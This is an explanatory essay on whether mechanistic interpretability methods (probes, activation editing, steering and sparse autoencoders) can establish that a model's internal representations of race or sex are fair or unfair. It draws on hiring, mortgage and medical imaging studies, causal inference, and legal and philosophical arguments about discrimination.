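# Can mechanistic interpretability show that a model's internal representations are fair or unfair?

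## The question, the tools and the chain of inference

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, computes its output from its input. Researchers in the field have found patterns inside language models that track race, sex and other sensitive attributes, meaning characteristics on which morality or the law restricts decisions. They can also alter such a pattern while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Recruitment platforms already use language models to screen applicants, and researchers have begun to test such models on mortgage applications, so it matters in practice whether evidence from inside a model can show that the model is fair or unfair.

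### A race direction in a screening model

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several language models 111 real résumés from information technology and told each model to act as a screening agent and answer yes or no on whether to interview the candidate. They submitted each résumé under different names, some associated with Black Americans and some with White Americans. The prompts also warned against discrimination. Without details about the employer, the four openly available models in the study recommended the two groups at rates within about two percentage points of each other. Gaps appeared when the prompt included details that a real employer might add (the company's name, its location, and a description of its culture from its careers page). The racial gap reached 11 points for Mistral Small 24B. All the racial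 gaps they found favoured Black candidates, and the gaps between the sexes favoured women.

Karvonen and Marks then used a separate set of short synthetic scenarios to record each model's internal numbers while it processed text about White people and text about Black people. They averaged the numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, loosely an arrow from one group to the other. During résumé screening, they adjusted the internal numbers so that every candidate sat halfway along this arrow. The gaps mostly fell below one point and never exceeded 2.5.

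Getting from these results to a verdict of unfairness or illegality takes four steps, and each needs evidence that the step before it does not supply. The first is that the models represent race, because they have a race direction. The second is that they were selecting by race, because neutralising that direction closed the gap. The third is that selecting by race is unfair, and the fourth is that in employment it is illegal. Every step might be right, but the last two need something other than experiments on networks.

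### What is inside a language model

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-12B, the Google model that Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested on mortgage decisions in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, has 48 layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between positions in the text, so the numbers at the end of a résumé can depend on the name at the top. A second module transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both modules add their results to the running list at each position, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. In the screening case, the relevant tokens are "Yes" and "No".

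An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at a given layer and position while it processes an input. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process, and the network learns its own way of doing the task. Some early researchers examined single numbers, called neurons, hoping each would have one meaning. Many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers moved on to patterns spread across many neurons.

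An internal representation is any pattern in a model's activations that carries information about some property of the input. The simplest such pattern is a direction, though a representation need not lie along a line. An activation made of three numbers would be a point in ordinary space, and real activations, which have thousands, can be treated the same way. Averaging the activations for each of two groups of inputs gives two points, and the line from one to the other is a direction. The position of any new activation along that line is a single number, which Karvonen and Marks set to the midpoint between the two averages. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

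For work on these patterns to count as mechanistic, Barez and colleagues require it to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches within the field. In reverse engineering, researchers take a network apart and then try to work out what each part does. This sometimes produces a circuit, a map of the components that jointly produce a behaviour and the connections between them. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a human concept and search the network for parts that correspond to it. The search for a race direction is concept-based, because the researcher chooses the category in advance, along with the names that are supposed to define it.

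### Reading and editing activations

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a model's activations. If it can predict from the activations alone whether a résumé had a Black-associated or a White-associated name, then the activations encode that distinction. "Encode" here means only that the information can be recovered, whether or not the model uses it.

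Ablation removes a component of the network or overwrites its activation with something uninformative. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), an earlier survey, lists zeros, averages over many inputs and random noise among the usual replacements. Erasure is more selective. It removes the information about one attribute and is meant to leave the rest intact. The choice of replacement matters. When Karvonen and Marks zeroed the race and gender directions in the Gemma-3 models, the models stopped producing valid answers, so they moved candidates to the midpoint instead.

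In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model. For example, the researcher runs the model on a résumé under the name Emily, runs it again under the name Lakisha, and copies one activation from the first run into the second. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it reveals which activations are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way reveals which activations break it when replaced.

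Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations, which pushes its internal state towards one group or the other. Tripathy and Buckmann used steering to push mortgage applications along a racial direction. The direction need not represent a sensitive attribute itself. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) intervenes on a direction for expertise in a hiring task with 111 résumés whose names signal race and gender, and finds that this direction influences the hiring decisions.

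All of these methods can start from a property that the researcher has already named, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't need one. It is a second network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary, which it learns during training. Researchers call these entries features and name them afterwards by inspecting the texts on which each is most active. The method does not always produce a clear label. Tripathy and Buckmann tried to trace the racial difference in their model to particular features but could not.

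Researchers often describe the editing experiments in terms of mediators, variables through which a cause has some or all of its effect. In the screening case, the name is the cause, the interview decision is the effect, and the activation's position along the race direction is a candidate mediator. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use these terms to tell the history of the field in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. In their account, probing flourished in the late 2010s, but researchers often did not test their claims causally, and experiments that changed activations became popular partly in response.

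### The matched-pair audit

Finding which part of a model mediates an effect of race requires a way to measure that effect. The standard method is the matched-pair audit, in which researchers submit cases that are identical except for a signal of the sensitive attribute and compare the decisions. Audits of language models mostly take their design from *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003). Earlier researchers had sent pairs of trained testers to job interviews, and a few British studies, the first in 1970, had used written applications. The studies with live testers were weaker because no two people match in everything but race, and the testers knew what the study was for.

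Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They typically sent four per advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively African American name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and checked them by asking people in public places in Chicago what race they would attribute to each applicant. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not perceive them as Black names. Applicants with White names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with African American names about 15. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan add in a footnote that, strictly, the experiment measures the effect of how racial a name sounds, not the effect of race itself.

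The design has since spread widely. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 140 field studies of human employers in 30 countries and cites one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. To audit language models, Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They had five models estimate a salary for each version under two different instructions about the recruiter's role. The male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1 to 3 percent. Differences by race were less consistent, and results from other studies of language models are also mixed. Keita and colleagues cite one study in which models favoured White over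 Hispanic applicants and another in which Black men received lower scores, while Karvonen and Marks found the preference for Black candidates described above.

Some of this disagreement may arise because auditors signal gender in different ways, and each audit measures only the effect of the signals it varies. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) varies only the applicant's full name between versions of a résumé. Keita and colleagues changed the name, pronouns, a line about affiliations and some descriptive wording together, because these tend to occur together in life. When they kept the wording constant on 300 résumés, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gender gap wherever they had a detectable effect.

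An audit also examines only the model's outputs, so it can establish that the name made a difference but not how. Models' written explanations of their decisions are little help. Karvonen and Marks searched those explanations in conditions where race or gender had measurably shifted the outcome and found no mention of either. An audit that finds no disparity doesn't show how the model represents the groups internally. Tripathy and Buckmann found equal approval rates for mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, but they found an internal difference between the two groups that grew through nearly the whole depth of the model.

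### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Association concerns which things occur together, such as whether résumés whose activations lie towards the Black-associated end of the direction get more interviews from the screening model. Intervention concerns what happens when somebody changes something, such as whether the interview rate changes if a researcher moves every activation to the midpoint. A counterfactual concerns how a particular past case would have turned out if something had been different. For example, the model rejected Greg Baker's résumé on Tuesday, and a counterfactual question is whether it would have recommended him that day if his activation had been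 at the other end.

Evidence from a lower level does not answer a question at a higher one. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) find that researchers often describe associations as if they showed control. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, but the reasoning applies directly to fairness. A successful probe shows that race can be decoded at some layer, but not that the layer does anything with it. If editing the activations there changes decisions, the researcher has shown an effect under the tested conditions but has not shown that this is *the* mechanism.

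Counterfactuals need extra care because moral and legal complaints often take that form. A researcher can rerun a network on exactly the same résumé with one activation altered, which can't be done with a human recruiter. The result shows how that change affects this model's output on this text, but not what Greg Baker's résumé would have looked like had he been Black, because that depends on how his life would have gone.

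### From encoding to unlawful discrimination

The quick argument from the race direction to the courtroom has at least seven premises. Each can hold while the next one fails.

1. The activations encode the attribute. This is a low bar, and even anonymised résumés may clear it: *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that race and gender remained quite predictable from job applications stripped of names, pronouns and other obvious signs.

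2. What they encode is the attribute, and not something correlated with it. Names also carry information about education, income and citizenship, so an arrow between two groups of names could track class as well as race, or instead of it.

3. The encoding affects decisions. A network can carry information that plays no part in a given output, much as a recruiter can notice an accent and disregard it.

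4. It does so in ordinary operation. Tripathy and Buckmann steered with up to forty times the average difference between their two groups. A decision might flip under a push of that size and stay put under anything a real application would produce.

5. The experiment singles out this mechanism. The technical word is identification: the evidence fits one causal answer and rules out its rivals. An edit might close a gap by neutralising race, or by disturbing something else on which the decision depends.

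6. The effect is unfair. A complete causal account would say what the model does with race. Whether that wrongs anybody depends on what a screener owes to applicants, and people who agree on every measurement can disagree about it.

7. The effect is unlawful, and a court may hear the evidence. US law, for instance, separates disparate treatment, which is treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. An unfair effect may fit neither category, and a judge may exclude an experiment that researchers find persuasive.

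An audit that finds a gap in interview rates can support a complaint of discrimination without anyone examining the network's internals. Someone who starts instead from the internals, with a direction and an edit that works, needs the seven premises.

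## What it means for a representation to encode a sensitive attribute

The first premise is that a model's activations encode a sensitive attribute. This requires only that someone who sees the activations can predict the attribute better than chance.

### Measuring recoverability

The simplest measure is probe accuracy. A researcher collects activations from inputs with known labels, trains a probe on some of them and counts how often it is right on the rest. Accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because if 80% of the patients in a dataset are White, a probe that always predicts "White" is right 80% of the time. Many studies therefore report the area under the curve (AUC). For two groups, this is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

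Mutual information doesn't depend on any particular probe. If A is the attribute and Z is the activation, then

I(A; Z) = H(A) − H(A | Z)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the attribute beforehand and H(A | Z) is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the activation. With two groups of equal size, the uncertainty beforehand is one bit, so mutual information runs from zero to one bit. Researchers can rarely calculate it exactly for activations made of thousands of numbers, and they fall back on probes. A successful probe proves that at least some information is there, but an unsuccessful one sets no upper limit.

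One proposal would write a mutual-information threshold into discrimination law, but mutual information doesn't reflect how hard the information is to extract. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input completely. A network that only copied a résumé from layer to layer would keep everything the résumé reveals about race.

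Probes also differ in the patterns they can detect. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold, so it can find an attribute that lies along a direction. If two of the numbers instead have the same sign for members of one group and opposite signs for members of the other, no linear probe could separate the groups, but a small neural network could do so perfectly.

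A sensitive attribute may be recoverable only from many parts of a representation taken together. It can be recoverable without a dedicated feature, such as a single neuron or dictionary entry that tracks the attribute and little else.

### Why encoding is nearly unavoidable

Suppose two groups of equal size differ slightly on some feature, such as the average sentence length in a cover letter. In each group the feature follows a bell curve with the same spread, and the group averages lie d standard deviations apart. The best way to guess a person's group from this feature is to pick the group whose average is closer to their value. This guess is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If d = 0.2, the guess is right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

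If we add up 100 such features, independent of one another within each group, the average sums for the two groups differ by 100 × 0.2 = 20 units. The standard deviation of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of features, so it is 10. The groups are therefore two standard deviations apart, and the best threshold identifies the group correctly with probability Φ(1), or 84% (the AUC is 0.92). Together the features carry almost half a bit of information about the group, compared with about 0.007 bits for each feature alone.

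None of these features looks like a proxy, a variable that predicts the sensitive attribute without being the attribute itself. An auditor who checked them one at a time would probably pass all hundred. The example depends on the features being independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.1 within the groups, the sum would identify the group correctly only about 62% of the time, and adding more similar features would hardly help.

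Medical records seem to contain many weak signals of sensitive attributes. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) finds that differences in the content and language of clinical notes predict race, and warns that models trained on notes that don't explicitly mention race may still propagate existing biases.

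A model may also have to encode race to make useful decisions. Suppose a lender's model approves people with higher incomes, and incomes differ between racial groups. The approvals then carry some information about race. The model computes them from its activations, so the activations must carry at least as much. If the last layer had no mutual information with race, the model would have to approve every racial group at the same rate, which is called demographic parity. A rule against encoding race would therefore impose demographic parity on every model.

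### When the probe does the work

A high score may reflect what the probe has learned more than how the network represents information. Hewitt and Liang studied this problem in ELMo, an early language model, using probes trained to label each word's part of speech. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary was given a random label, so that every occurrence of "dog" might be labelled an adverb. Grammatical information in ELMo's representations could not help with this task, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label.

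A small neural network probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity. The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network's selectivity was 4.5 points and the linear probe's was 26.

A probe for race could go wrong in the same way. If a researcher trains it on a few dozen first names, it may memorise the list. Retraining the probe on the same names with random labels would expose this, as would testing it on names left out of its training data.

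*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly a probe can describe the labels given the activations. This accounts for the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy, so it reflects how easily the attribute can be extracted. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption behind control tasks, that random labels prevent the representation from helping. The paper's own probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang assign a random label to each distinct word, so a representation that makes words easy to tell apart also makes the control task easier.

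Controls remain standard practice, and researchers now design them to rule out specific rival explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a given activation will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the model's written reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. The study therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position and retrains the probes. At the layers it focuses on, all 50 probes trained on the real labels outperform their counterparts trained on shuffled labels. For race, a researcher could shuffle the labels among candidates from the same university to test whether the probe detects more about race than the university alone would predict.

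### Gender after debiasing

Before today's language models, much language software represented each word by a fixed list of numbers called a word embedding. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed debiasing embeddings by finding a gender direction, roughly the line from "she" to "he", and setting every supposedly neutral word's position along it to zero. A later method trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in one number, which users could drop.

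In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested both debiasing methods. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest male or female associations before debiasing and trained a classifier to predict those associations from the debiased embeddings of 1,000 of them. On the other 4,000, the classifier was right 88.9% of the time with the first method and 96.5% with the second. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. They warn that a résumé classifier could still learn to favour men from such stereotyped cues.

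Their classifier could draw curved boundaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining information was nonlinear or lay along other directions. Researchers soon developed methods for removing information that lies along several directions. Barez and colleagues describe one from 2020 that fits a linear probe, removes the direction it found, and repeats. The race edit by Karvonen and Marks fixed each candidate's position along only one direction, so race may well have remained recoverable from the rest of the activation even though the interview gap closed.

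### Race in chest X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Known physical differences predicted race far less well, with an AUC of 0.55 for body-mass index alone and about 0.65 for age, sex, disease and body build together. The signal had no clear location, since in most cases one ninth of the image was almost as good as the whole. The networks also performed well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

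Gichoya and colleagues conclude that proxies do not explain the result. That seems too strong, because a few measured variables reached an AUC of 0.65 and there may be many weaker ones that nobody measured. They also acknowledge that a combination of features could be partly responsible. The signal also varies with the type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could not predict race with similar accuracy from heart ultrasound videos. The models' predictions appeared to depend on known confounders and transferred poorly between institutions.

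Researchers trained these networks to predict race, so their success does not show whether a network trained to detect disease uses race. Gichoya and colleagues found that they could predict race from a disease model's internal features. They wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes, but acknowledged that their study established no new disparities.

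In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues showed why the inference fails. They froze a disease detection model and replaced its final layer with one trained to predict race, which amounts to a linear probe. Then they did the same with networks that could not have learned about race from X-rays. The AUCs below come from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays.

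| Network that supplied the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, but race could be predicted from its features as accurately as from the disease model's. Even a network with random weights preserved some information about race. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports a similar pattern in mammograms, where race could be predicted from breast density models with an AUC of about 0.8, whether or not their training data included racial variation.

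Two tasks can also use the same features even when their outputs are unrelated. Suppose a network computes two independent, normally distributed quantities, x and y, with equal variance. The layer that detects disease uses x + y, and the probe for race uses x − y. Both need x and y, but knowing one result gives no information about the other. Glocker and colleagues therefore treat a successful probe as necessary, but not sufficient, for showing that a disease model uses race. For a linear probe, success is necessary only because the layer that makes the final decision is also linear. In the middle of a language model, a linear probe could miss nonlinear information that later layers could use.

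The disease model could still be unfair. It performed worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients even after Glocker and colleagues balanced the test data for race, age and disease. They also caution that their methods could miss a weak influence of race.

Later studies have reached different conclusions. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained many models to detect disease, using different settings, and compared how strongly each model encoded an attribute with how much its error rates differed between groups. The correlation was between 0.59 and 0.82, depending on the disease and the attribute (0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs). Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode an attribute without using it, and some other effect of the training settings could have raised both quantities. *Detecting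 shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* addresses this more directly by varying the strength of the encoding and checking whether the fairness measures change with it.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a wide separation between encoding a patient characteristic and using it linearly. They trained linear classifiers on the fixed features of general-purpose image models. Probes recovered whether a patient was Black or White with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing the linear trace of race lowered the AUC for detecting medical findings by only 0.0015. Removing heart failure, which probes recovered less well, lowered it by 0.018. Detection performance still differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069, and removing the linear trace of race hardly changed this gap.

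Those drops of 0.0015 and 0.018 measure only linear use. After the removal, a small neural network still recovered race with an AUC of 0.91, and a nonlinear classifier might have used the information that remained. Kim and colleagues therefore also erased five of the attributes with a nonlinear method and found the same order, with heart failure and age mattering most and sex and race least. They also measured fairness differently from Yang and colleagues, who trained whole networks for each disease and compared error rates at a fixed decision threshold. The two results are compatible, but together they show that there is no general rule for predicting the size of a disparity from the strength of an encoding.

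### What sparse autoencoders find

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, passed hospital discharge summaries through two of Google's Gemma-2 language models and used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features. They then looked for the features that best predicted whether the patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The best single feature reached an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

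In both models this feature was active on phrases such as "African American". In the smaller model it was also active on conditions more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour, and on mentions of cocaine, incarceration and gunshot wounds. Any short label would leave out part of this pattern. Labels can also depend on which texts researchers inspect. A public catalogue describes another feature as relating to vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in hospital notes it was often active on heart valve replacements.

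Ahsan and Wallace then increased the activity of the race feature while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing the corresponding features for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. They chose the size of the increase partly because it produced many "yes" answers, so the figures show how much the feature can affect answers when strongly increased, not how much it normally contributes.

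Removing the feature had a large effect on the simple task of writing fictional case descriptions of cocaine abuse, where the smaller model's share of Black patients fell from 88% to 46%. On more realistic tasks, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models the same medical case twice, changing only the patient's stated race. This changed how strongly the models leaned towards "yes" or "no" in all five combinations of task and model they report. They then set every feature they had identified as racial to zero, seven in one model and nine in the other. The racial difference stayed the same in three combinations and shrank slightly in the other two.

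This is direct evidence that a search for race features can miss information about race. The two versions of each case differed only in race, so information about race must have reached the output, and removing the named features left most of its effect intact. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks race may be dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts. The hundred weak features in the earlier example show how that could happen, since none of them would be labeled "race". As Joshi and colleagues point out, finding one description of the activations with a sparse autoencoder does not rule out others. So although Tripathy and Buckmann failed to trace their mortgage model's racial difference to particular features, the model may still have represented race.

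Public descriptions of such work can confuse encoding an attribute with using it. In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, Ahsan says that when the tool detects a race feature, she can tell that race is "informing the output". An active feature shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In the realistic tasks, removing those features barely changed the output.

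### What encoding alone supports

Gichoya and colleagues see the ease of predicting race as an enormous risk for every use of AI in medical imaging, and recommend auditing models' performance by race, sex and age. Such audits are a sensible response to encoding, but encoding alone does not show that a model is unfair. If it did, a network with random weights would also be unfair. Removing the encoded information can also do harm. Ahsan and Wallace do not aim for demographic parity in medicine because a model might then ignore clinical facts associated with race.

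The output cannot carry more information about race than the activations that produce it, so a strong encoding makes a large influence possible, and a true absence of information would rule one out. Barez and colleagues count auditing for sensitive information among the proper uses of probes, along with generating hypotheses for causal tests. They do not accept a probe's success as proof that the model uses an attribute, or a poor score as proof that the attribute is absent.

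The strength of an encoding is not a good guide to which attribute to test first. In the X-ray models that Kim and colleagues studied, an attribute's statistical association with the medical finding explained about half the variation in how much the classifiers depended on that attribute. Adding the strength of the encoding explained less than one percentage point more. They recommend that hospitals start with the attributes most closely associated with the finding in their own patients. For a hiring model, this would mean starting with the attributes most closely associated with past hiring decisions, even if a probe recovers others more accurately.

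## Whether the direction stands for race, or for something that goes with it

Researchers call the difference between two average activations a race direction because they chose the two sets of inputs to differ in race. But the subtraction captures every average difference between the sets, and the second premise fails if the difference that matters is something other than race.

### What the subtraction captures

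Suppose a model's activations are roughly sums of contributions from different properties of the input. Let r be what a change in perceived race adds to the activation, and c what a change in perceived social class adds. If the names in one set differ from those in the other by a full step in race and half a step in class, the difference between the averages is

v = r + ½c

Properties with the same average in both sets cancel out, but any others still affect the direction, and collecting more text of the same kind doesn't remove them. Distinctively Black and distinctively White names may differ in the class, age, religion or nationality they suggest, and in how common they are. Language models often process a common name as one token and split a rare name into several, which can change the activations for reasons unrelated to race.

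An edit that closes a gap doesn't show which of these properties caused the gap. The two averages differ by exactly v, so moving every activation to the midpoint along v makes the averages identical. Any later step that only takes a weighted sum of the activation then gives both groups the same average score. If a screening model ignored race and marked down candidates who seemed poor, the edit would still close the racial gap.

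This guarantee covers only the inputs used to compute v. Karvonen and Marks computed their directions from synthetic scenarios and applied them to real résumés, so their success is evidence that some relevant difference appears in both kinds of text. Class could be part of that difference.

### What names signal to people

In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 people in the United States which race or ethnicity they associated with first names from New York birth records. They identified Black names as Black 92% of the time for the quarter of names with the least educated mothers, and 60% of the time for the quarter with the most educated mothers. The pattern held after Gaddis allowed for how often Black mothers chose each name. For example, about 92% of both DaQuans and Jabaris had Black mothers, but only 13% of DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared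 with 57% of Jabaris'.

Researchers who pick the names that people most reliably read as Black will tend to pick names from less educated families, so a clearer signal of race may also be a stronger signal of class. Surnames also affect the race people infer. Respondents read Black first names as Black 75% of the time when the names appeared alone, 82.5% with a Black surname and 66.5% with a White one. Gaddis suggests that such choices of names may help explain why three audits of similar questions in the same period reached different conclusions about racial discrimination. The audit that found no discrimination had paired generic or White first names with Black surnames.

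People also infer class directly from names. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys of 11,530 people, covering 1,000 full names. Respondents expected people with White and Asian names to have more education and income than people with Black names, and expected people with Hispanic names to have the least. In one survey, respondents also learned what degree the person held. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names, but the gap was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

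Bertrand and Mullainathan, by contrast, found little evidence that the employers in their experiment inferred class from names. Both findings may be right, because a survey prompts people to think about a name, as Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge, while an employer reading a résumé can also see the applicant's schools and jobs.

A language model's associations come from its training text and may differ from either group's. Julian Nyarko, a law professor who studies bias in these models, says in Stanford Law School's *A Square Peg, a Round Hole, and the Future of Antidiscrimination Law* that a model may treat a name as a proxy for many social and economic associations. Before an audit, researchers can ask the model to guess the race, age, income and religion of people with each name, then choose sets of names for which its guesses differ only in race.

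### Tests that narrow the meaning

Researchers can test this by changing how the input signals race. Stating that the applicant is Black avoids the problem of rare names, but such a statement is unusual on a résumé and may activate what the model has learned about discrimination. A college can also signal race, as in another experiment by Karvonen and Marks, but colleges differ in reputation and location too. For gender, researchers can change the pronouns. If intervening on a direction computed from names also removes a gap produced by colleges, the rarity of the names can't be the whole explanation. But this test can't separate race from an association that comes with every signal. If the model links Black people with poverty, for example, names, colleges and explicit statements may all activate that link.

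A placebo contrast compares two groups of the same race. The simplest version splits a list of White names at random and computes a "direction" between the halves, to show how large a difference the choice of names alone can produce. Suppose an activation has 4,000 numbers, each varying from name to name with a standard deviation of 1. The averages for two random groups of 20 names will typically be about 20 units apart, because √(4,000 × 2/20) = 20. A real difference of 0.2 between races in every number would add up to a distance of only about 13. Putting the same 20 names into more sentences wouldn't shrink the chance difference, because the variation is between names.

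In another version, the researcher varies class, for example by comparing names like DaQuan with names like Jabari. The resulting class direction can then be compared with the race direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. If r and c in the earlier example are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between v and c is 0.45. The researcher could subtract the class component from v and test whether the remainder still changes decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann used a within-race placebo in their mortgage study.

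Gaddis's results suggest that even this contrast won't cleanly separate race from class. People read names like DaQuan as Black more reliably than names like Jabari, so the supposed class direction would also partly reflect race. White names have the same problem, because respondents were less likely to read them as White when they came from less educated families.

Researchers can also test whether a direction transfers to a new dataset with different names, wording and decisions. If it does, that rules out explanations specific to the first dataset, such as one group's scenarios happening to mention more hospitals. The direction could still stand for something that goes with race in both datasets, as class probably does.

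Finally, researchers can move candidates along the race direction and check whether the model's estimates of their age, education or income also change. If none do, the direction probably doesn't combine those attributes. If estimated income falls as candidates move towards the Black end, the direction may include class because the names differed in class, which would be a flaw in the experiment. Alternatively, the model may infer lower income from race itself, and that inference may be part of how it discriminates.

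### The objection that nobody can switch race alone

All these tests assume that race is one property among several and could, in principle, vary while the others stay fixed. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, and Lily Hu, a philosopher, reject this assumption. They present their view mainly in Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020).

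1. On the usual account, a decision is racially discriminatory if race caused it, meaning that an otherwise identical candidate of another race would have fared differently. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) finds this idea both in formal definitions of algorithmic fairness and in US law.

2. Measuring such an effect requires changing race and leaving everything else alone. In a causal diagram, this means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that someone could alter without disturbing the rest, a condition called modularity.

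3. Race is a social status, and relations such as segregated housing, unequal schooling and unequal policing are part of what it consists of. They stand to race somewhat as sodium stands to salt, as constituents and not as effects.

4. Nobody can therefore change race while holding those relations fixed. What a researcher can change in isolation is a sign of race, such as skin colour or a name.

5. A reaction to the bare sign is not what makes racial discrimination a distinctive wrong. An employer who disliked freckles would be irrational, but freckles don't mark a place in a social hierarchy. To identify discrimination, we need an account of the social category and a moral view of how to treat people given what that category is.

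Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the second premise with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women applied more often to competitive departments, and the gap vanished within departments. Pearl's diagram of the case has a direct arrow from sex to admission, which he treats as discrimination, and another route through choice of department. To separate the two routes, we have to imagine changing an applicant's sex without changing the department, or the reverse. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) raises the same objection to Pearl's view that employment cases depend on what would happen if only the employee's race were changed.

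Despite her objection, Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audits can produce evidence of discrimination. She thinks they persuade us because we already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response, not because they isolate an effect of race alone.

Most social scientists would accept the third premise. The dispute is mainly over whether it rules out causal tests.

### Changing the signal instead

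The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the decision-maker instead of the candidate. The cause is then the race the decision-maker perceives, which an experimenter can influence at a definite moment. Researchers therefore don't need to ask whether the candidate could have been of another race.

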